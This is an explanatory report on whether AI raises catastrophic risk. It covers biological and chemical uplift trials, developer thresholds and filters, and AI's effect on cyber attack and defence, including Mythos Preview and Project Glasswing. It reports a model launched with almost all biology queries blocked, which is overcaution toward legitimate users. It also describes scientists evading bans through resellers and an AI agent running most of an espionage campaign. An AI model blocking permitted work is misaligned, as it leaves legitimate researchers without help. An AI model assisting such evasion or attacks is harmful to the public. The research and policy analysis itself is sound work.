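One version of the argument is that AI speeds up discovery, so all the dangerous inventions arrive sooner and humanity has less time to prepare. The counterargument is that general cognitive labour should speed up protection too. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 25. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, they arrive in two years and two and a half, and the time without a defence shrinks from five years to six months. Treaties, factories and public trust don't speed up tenfold, however, so this version is strongest for dangers that need a political or industrial response as well as a scientific one.

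The vulnerable world version is closest to Bostrom's. It holds that some technologies may give small groups great destructive power without giving anyone else a matching defence, that some people would use them, and that advanced AI may be such a technology or produce one. AI Impacts records two replies. The first is that it isn't clear how much the argument raises the probability. The second is that many other technologies also speed up progress, so AI may be no worse than they are. The second reply would fail if AI helped untrained people much more than textbooks and search engines do, which is another empirical question.

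The version about unpopular projects starts from the fact that large projects have always needed many willing people. This has made it hard to carry out a project that most people would refuse to join, and harder still when others would try to stop it. An AI that did most of the work would remove this obstacle. In a hypothetical conspiracy where each member has a 1% chance of reporting it, a group of five would stay secret 95% of the time, a group of 100 would stay secret 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never would. Replacing 995 of those 1,000 people with software would raise the chance of secrecy from almost zero to 95%.

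The counterargument is that this shows an effect exists, but not how large it is. The effect may be smaller than the example suggests, because Aum Shinrikyo kept hundreds of people loyal without much interference, so involving many people does not always expose a plot. An AI might also refuse to help, or its provider might notice what it was doing. But in the right circumstances this version could matter more than easily available advice, because it removes the need for accomplices as well as skill.

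The accident version of the argument has the fewest steps, since it requires only more powerful technologies and the usual human mistakes. AI Impacts lists no counterargument to it, but one is that the number of accidents depends on the rate of mistakes as well as the number of hazards. If AI doubled the number of laboratories doing risky work and cut the accident rate in each by two-thirds, total accidents would fall by a third. Laboratories could measure whether AI makes their work safer, although rare, enormous accidents would hardly appear in their records.

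### Which steps need superintelligence

None of the four versions needs an AI that surpasses people in general, but they don't all need the same thing.

| Version | What AI has to do | Least ability that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Faster discovery | Add research labour | Human-level help in large quantities |
| Vulnerable world | Find a dangerous technique, or help many people use one | Human-level help if the technique is already known; perhaps narrow superhuman ability if it isn't |
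| Unpopular projects | Replace most of a project's staff | Human-level ability across most of the project's tasks |
| Accidents | Put more hazardous technology into use | Human-level help in large quantities |

The version about unpopular projects requires the most capable AI. An AI that replaces nearly all the staff must be competent at planning, research, purchasing and troubleshooting, which is close to artificial general intelligence, even if it does none of these better than a good employee. Software also can't do physical work without equipment or people. The vulnerable world version can work with a much less capable AI if a dangerous technique already exists and people lack only the skill to use it.

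Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can make other existential risks worse without any new abilities, through effects that researchers have already documented. They focus on how AI changes the balance of power and the security of information. Their claim is more modest than the catastrophic tools argument because AI only has to weaken a society's ability to handle a danger, without supplying the weapon.

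Superintelligence is essential to some related arguments, such as Joy's fear that robots will displace humanity and a case that Bostrom classes as Type-2a, in which competing developers each feel pressure to launch a superintelligent machine before it is safe. It would also strengthen every premise of the catastrophic tools argument, since a much more intelligent system could presumably discover more and replace more people. Whether anything less than superintelligence could produce a tool capable of causing extinction is a separate dispute that arose later.

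Some prominent supporters of the argument stated it conditionally. AI Impacts quotes Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funded early work on AI risk, as writing in 2016 that the potential damage was "nearly limitless" if AI caused enough acceleration of a powerful enough technology. The same page quotes Yoshua Bengio, who found in 2024 that the few existing studies gave no clear evidence that general-purpose AI made it easier for malicious people to obtain pathogens than the internet already did. He added that researchers had barely assessed larger future threats and could not easily rule them out.

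## Whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons, 2022 to 2026

Bengio's cautious 2024 summary rested on a few small studies. Researchers have since run larger ones, including a trial in which novices spent eight weeks in a working laboratory. One AI company has also described cases of scientists using its models for worrying research. Almost all of this work concerns biology, and there is much less public evidence about chemical weapons.

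### The first evidence, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 a drug discovery team reported that a model built to find medicines could also propose poisons. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some known and others new.

The list consisted of predictions, and the team did not make or use any of the new molecules. Predicting that a molecule is toxic does not show whether anyone could produce it in quantity, store it or expose people to it. Aum Shinrikyo chose a suitable poison that chemists had known for half a century, but had trouble making and using it. New candidates would probably matter more to a state with chemists and factories than to a group like that.

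Chatbots raised a different worry, that they might teach people who knew very little. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens and ways of acquiring them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much more people could do with chatbots than without them.

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people using AI with people using only the internet. In the study by the research organisation RAND, 12 teams of three people planned a biological attack on paper, each in one of four invented scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Each team had up to 80 hours, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale, and teams with AI scored 0.22 points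 lower on average. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken a university biology course. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one.

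Both studies were small, with a dozen plans in one and about 25 people in each group in the other, so they could have missed any uplift that wasn't large. They also assessed only written work, so they couldn't show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory.

### Why developers tightened safeguards in 2025

By the spring of 2025, the best models outscored specialists on difficult written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists tested in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%.

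Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people acquire biological or chemical weapons (*System card*, 2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that small trials with novices contributed to the decision, and that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

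A company that acts because it can't rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. It may be unable to rule it out because its tests are weak or because its model is strong. Acting on this basis still reversed the burden of proof, since developers had previously released models unless a test showed a problem.

### Where the thresholds stood in autumn 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. By October it was treating even Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as having reached CB-1.

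Models above the lower threshold have automated filters that try to detect and block requests for this kind of help. Opus 5.5 has broader limits, which also restrict biology research that could be helpful or harmful.

Anthropic's strongest models have come closer to the higher threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold too, "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged the same of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

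Anthropic changed the threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of changes to companies' policies, notes that the old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face, a model that greatly helped a moderately resourced team without replacing a leading specialist could have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

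Outside reviewers have questioned how Anthropic reaches these verdicts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the company relies on labour-intensive tests, which are hard to repeat for every release when releases come every few weeks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic introduced safeguards against help with new weapons while judging that the model was below the threshold for that risk. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks.

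Safeguards also restrict legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then reduced the number of diverted queries by about 85% in August 2026. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

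### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A threshold is a company's judgement of what somebody could do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of people's actual performance, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques.

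An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

The participants then worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for doing the tasks, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

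The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit from AI on this measure, but the data are compatible with anything from a cut of three-quarters in the success rate to a rise of about 160%.

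The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if AI had helped a good deal.

The secondary results lean towards a small benefit from AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team compared several tasks and excluding dropouts can disturb the balance that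 random assignment creates. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

After seeing how few people in either group finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it improves the chance at all. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, so AI seems to have helped people get started and get further.

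Between the second and the eighth week, participants who used AI became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys tacit knowledge that a written answer leaves out. Heavier AI use did not predict success at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences.

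Hong and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Both choices made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. However, the trial ended in August 2025, and newer models make fewer of the errors that hindered participants. The team warns against using its figures as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the work and advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

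The researchers were also surprised that over half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. They had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of what Ouagrham-Gormley called tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up alone than her account suggests. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, which supports her account of the rest.

### Novices at a computer

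In the same month, Zhang and colleagues published a study with a very different result. They gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, none of which needed a laboratory. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks lasting up to 13 hours.

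In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while specialists without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the specialists on three of the four sets of questions for which the study had expert scores. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, since the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so some participants probably rejected good answers or made them worse.

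Nearly 90% of the people with access to AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them. Most of this work used models released before developers introduced stricter safeguards in 2025.

| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Eight weeks |
| Success with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI as well | Over 17% | 5.2% |
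| Main estimate | Odds multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Chance multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Better models can't explain the gap between the two studies, because both used models of much the same generation. Chance probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, since even the largest effect reasonably consistent with the laboratory data, 2.62-fold, is smaller than the rise in accuracy in the computer-based study.

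Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A novice can complete a computer task by copying the answer from the screen, but in a laboratory somebody has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong, and try again. AI also has to help with the steps where people get stuck. In the trial it seems to have helped most with growing cells, but most people failed at other steps, so the improvement hardly affected how many finished the core sequence.

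For one computer task, the researchers gave everyone the published paper that the problem was based on. The group without AI scored 58.2%, slightly higher than the 53.4% scored by the group with AI. Errors in how the team presented the task make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and that people who already have it gain less from AI.

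The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some people in the computer study had tested AI models or written instructions for them, while those in the laboratory study had an afternoon of training. If a lack of skill with AI held the laboratory group back, uplift could grow as people get used to these tools, even if the models stop improving.

### Whether the skill barrier will last

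Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. They also describe a later analysis, which concludes that such trials understate the danger because tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than people think. That analysis found that newer models can give accurate guidance through a complete procedure with a dangerous virus. Accurate guidance is necessary for this kind of uplift, but nobody can tell from the model's answers whether a novice could follow it, which is what the trial was designed to test.

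Automation could reduce the need for laboratory skill. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues cite, a laboratory robot followed programs written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly. Another robotic system grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and two systems built on GPT-4 planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment. All of this work took place in well-equipped laboratories with scientists in charge. An unskilled person would still need access to such a laboratory, but might then need much less practice.

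Some specialised biological models have designed new proteins that work, and two produced genetic sequences from which scientists made 16 viable viruses that infect only bacteria. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, a useful step in developing drugs. But no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. A dangerous pathogen would need several properties at once, and a new sequence may have none of them.

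These specialised models are often easy to get. One survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and closely examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those 57, it classed some as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of these were fully open source. Most such models work on genetic or protein sequences and can't refuse a request as a chatbot can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining them with general-purpose AI agents may create abilities that don't show up when developers test each alone.

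### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Uplift studies measure what people could do with AI, but until 2026 there was almost no public evidence of what anyone had tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions, countries and biological agents, and did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

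In one case, a service that resold access to AI models had dozens of life scientists among its users. Anthropic's filters blocked a request concerning funding for research at a military institute to make a virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and began sending sensitive requests to other developers' models.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on a pathogen with pandemic potential. The filters blocked this work on all but Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

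The safeguards worked less well in the other three cases. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Two more researchers redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters hardly interfered with their work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from obtaining known mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't tell beneficial research of this kind from harmful research, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

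Two outside experts who read the findings before publication were alarmed. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not go that far. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the military case into a weapon.

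The cases are evidence that scientists with links to states want these models enough to get around restrictions. It is hard to tell from them how common this is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run themselves.

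They also concern different people from those in the trials. These were trained scientists, some with laboratories and colleagues, so the lack of practical skill that stopped most of the novices would not have stopped them. AI's value to such people depends on how much time it saves or how many more ideas it lets them test. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed and breadth, and note that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the experts have a state's resources.

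### How long each defence takes

Screening is the earliest safeguard, because companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders before shipping them, but U.S. law did not require this. Federal Times' opinion piece *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024) pointed out that some providers did not screen orders or verify their customers. TechYes reports that in 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's AI division signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening compulsory.

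Most screening compares DNA orders with known dangerous sequences. Researchers have shown that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that existing systems didn't reliably recognise them. They told the providers before publishing, and revised software then caught far more of the redesigned versions. Lawfare argues that screening will remain insufficient because a provider can't match a new protein to anything on its list. Laboratories with machines that make DNA could also avoid screening entirely unless manufacturers build it into the machines.

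Disease surveillance works once people are infected. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tests wastewater and nasal swabs from travellers at airports, which can detect a known pathogen within days or weeks of its arrival. According to the Federal Times article, existing systems may not detect an unfamiliar one.

Early warning matters a great deal because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner leaves an eighth as many cases to contain. Without a response, one case would become about a million in 100 days.

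Vaccines take the longest. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and one company had designed its vaccine within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December, after large trials. By the end of 2021 about 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had. Governments and researchers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

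Vaccine design took days in 2020 and everything else took months, so better design tools alone would have saved little time. AI could help more if it were used to prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, or to speed up trials and manufacturing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for public investment in AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics and medical treatments. Chan and colleagues describe a related proposal to give qualified defenders early access to frontier models.

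### Whether more investment ends up favouring defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens out of their analysis, but their four conditions for OD-scaling can be applied to pathogens too. Whether pathogens meet those conditions depends on what counts as a point that the attacker might exploit.

For a single known disease, the points are people. If a vaccine protects almost everyone who takes it, an attack on a vaccinated person achieves very little, so local defence superiority holds. An unprotected community is a gap where an infection can enter and spread, so the gap exploitation and aggregative success conditions also hold.

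Defensive saturation is easier to reach against a contagious disease than in software, because defenders don't have to protect everyone. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune. Once more than two-thirds of people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak shrinks. With a vaccine that fully protects 90% of those who take it, vaccinating about 74% of the population is enough. But if each case would infect 15 others, more than 93% of people must be immune, and that vaccine would fall short even if everybody took it.

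Growing investment can therefore eventually favour defence against a known disease with a good vaccine, as the eradication of smallpox shows. The outlook is worse for unknown diseases, because the points to defend are all the pathogens that somebody might find or design, and a vaccine against one may do nothing against the next. Nobody can list all these pathogens, let alone defend against them all. This resembles the version of the software model in which every release brings new flaws.

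Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Good masks and cleaner indoor air work against many airborne diseases, and a surveillance system could look for any genetic sequence that is spreading unusually fast. If such measures became cheap and effective enough to use nearly everywhere, they could make saturation possible for new diseases too. They would have to be in place before an outbreak, because they can't prevent infections that happen before they arrive.

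The model also compares sides that invest equally, but governments can far outspend a small group. In 2004, the United States set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments, almost 190 times the highest estimate of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on chemical weapons. Defenders may therefore be much further along the curve than attackers. AI could reduce this advantage by doing research that a small group could never have hired people to do, although the group would still need money for laboratories and materials.

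Chemical weapons fit the conditions poorly, since nobody can protect every public place against poison. But they are less of a threat to civilisation because poison doesn't reproduce.

### Two views of the balance

People who think offence has the advantage argue that an attacker picks the pathogen, the place and the day, while defenders must prepare for many possibilities and then persuade millions of people to cooperate. Susan Monarez, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that AI could let people create pathogens "we may not be able to stop once released". The argument is strongest for a new and highly contagious disease. It is weaker for a lone attacker, who must first succeed at work that 94% of the novices failed at in a supplied laboratory, and weaker still for a government, whose own population would be exposed.

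Others hold that existing measures are enough. In April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the worrying answers scientists had obtained from their chatbots reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Experts added that an attack would still require significant expertise. The history of failed programmes and the main result of the laboratory trial support them.

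But that evidence is mostly about amateurs and about models from 2025 or earlier. In September, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models as about the previous year's. By then, the companies' leaders had asked for a law on screening, which suggests that existing measures were not enough.

RAND's 2024 study found no measurable change in risk, but RAND now takes a middle position. Its August report, summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable. It recommends nine measures, including tighter limits on access to the most dangerous biological data and public health preparations that would make an attack less likely to succeed. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She wants several layers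 of protection because each has gaps. Some layers could be ready sooner than others. A developer can change a filter within weeks, but a law on DNA orders has to get through Congress, and cleaner air in public buildings would take years of construction.

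## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders of software, 2025 to 2026

A software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, much faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine or replace a ventilation system. Attackers can move just as fast, and an AI can carry out a cyberattack without hands, materials or a laboratory. If AI is changing the balance between attack and defence, the change should appear in software first, and researchers now have several months of field data in which to look for it.

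### What people expected in 2025

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer. AI could give terrorists and other unskilled groups expertise they lack, and more attempts make a success more likely. But even modest AI could check vast amounts of code that people lack the time or interest to check. Defenders can also run the most capable models they can afford, while attackers often have to keep their activity small enough to escape notice.

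Lohn also predicted that installing patches, which are repairs to programs, would hold defenders back. Writing a patch has rarely been the main difficulty, and installing it usually takes much longer because an update may require a restart, disrupt other systems or cause an outage. He therefore expected AI to help more by testing patches than by writing them.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* called firms that rely on old software and seldom update it "trailing-edge organizations". It cited a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many trailing-edge organizations had avoided harm because skilled attackers were scarce, which AI could change. Firms usually increase their security spending only after an attack.

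In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions by itself, to carry out most of an espionage campaign. This supported the prediction that AI could replace the labour of skilled attackers. But it was a single case, known mainly from Anthropic, whose model the attackers had used, and it wasn't enough to show whether attacks were becoming more common or more successful.

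### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says such models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws and using them in attacks. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Programmers have since fixed both.

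Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at reasoning and writing code. The company says Mythos Preview was not better than the best human specialists. But it could do in bulk what only a few people could do at all, so it falls somewhere between human-level help in large quantities and narrow superhuman ability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude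 Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many of the organisations that are slow to update have small, weakly defended systems.

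Other models soon came close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts, less than a month after the Mythos announcement. In mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder describes the second target as an industrial control system and says the institute was building harder tests with active defences.

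### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

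The partners found flaws quickly. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The change of model may not account for the whole difference, because the browser versions differed and Mozilla may not have put the same effort into both searches.

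The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. Some of the evidence that Mythos was ahead is about exploiting flaws, which is weaker evidence that it is better at finding them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a test of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks, in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 21.4. Anthropic itself says that publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

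### What happened at the firms with access

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the launch as a natural experiment. He collected 177,104 software flaws publicly disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026, and looked at how these disclosures changed for 13 firms with access to Mythos Preview. These were the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models, so none of them could join later. A second group is 26 large firms without access at the launch, all from other countries. Mosk compares the 13 firms with this group only up to May 2026, because around 150 more organisations joined the programme in June and Anthropic did not name them. In both comparisons he measures how much more one group changed than the other, which removes any constant difference between them.

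| Outcome at the 13 firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two-thirds, from 1.4% | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Smaller fall, not statistically significant | Down about two-thirds, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

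Compared with the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm each month to an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra flaws were not trivial. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely.

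The rise compared with the other large firms, about 40%, is much smaller than the rise in the main comparison and only borderline significant. It covers only the first two months, when the effect was also weaker in the main comparison, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the main comparison may partly reflect other differences between American and Chinese firms, and the effect of access to Mythos is less certain than "more than doubled" suggests.

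At the average firm with access, the number of published flaws found by its own staff rose from about four a month to 32. These internal finds account for about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers also roughly tripled, though these researchers had no access to Mythos and many were newcomers. So Mythos can't have found all the extra flaws itself. Publicly available AI tools may have helped the newcomers, but Mosk's data don't show which tools they used.

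After the launch, established outside researchers shifted towards other firms' code. Many of them earn bug bounties, which software firms pay for reports of flaws. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese firms. Some of the programme's benefit may therefore have spread to firms outside it.

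### Why a lower share does not mean fewer attacks

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but this could happen without any drop in attacks if firms disclosed more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed roughly 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If disclosures double to 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves to about 0.9%. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established".

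The number of flaws exploited is more informative, and it did not change significantly. Mosk found no sign that publishing so many more flaws helped attackers, which had been a serious worry because anyone can learn from a disclosure where to look. He also found no sign that attackers were less active. His data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them, attackers should eventually exploit fewer zero-days. That number hasn't dropped yet. Mosk expects a delay because, before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms also have only about four such cases a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

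The study has other limits. It counts only disclosed flaws, and nobody knows how many remain. The Chinese firms are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government and restricts what they may share abroad. They also have their own AI tools, so the comparison shows what Mythos adds to other AI, not what AI adds to human work. Most importantly, Mosk assumes that attackers did not have Mythos, so his results don't show what happens when both sides have it.

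He found no slowdown in repairs. For flaws that an independent programme reported to software companies, his estimates rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time companies took to fix them. But this evidence covers only flaws that companies went on to fix and disclose. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The larger figure comes from about 50 organisations, but the gap still suggests that many known flaws were waiting for a patch, including at large companies.

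### What happened to volunteer-maintained software

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Businesses depend on this code, but volunteers maintain much of it. A public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
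| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

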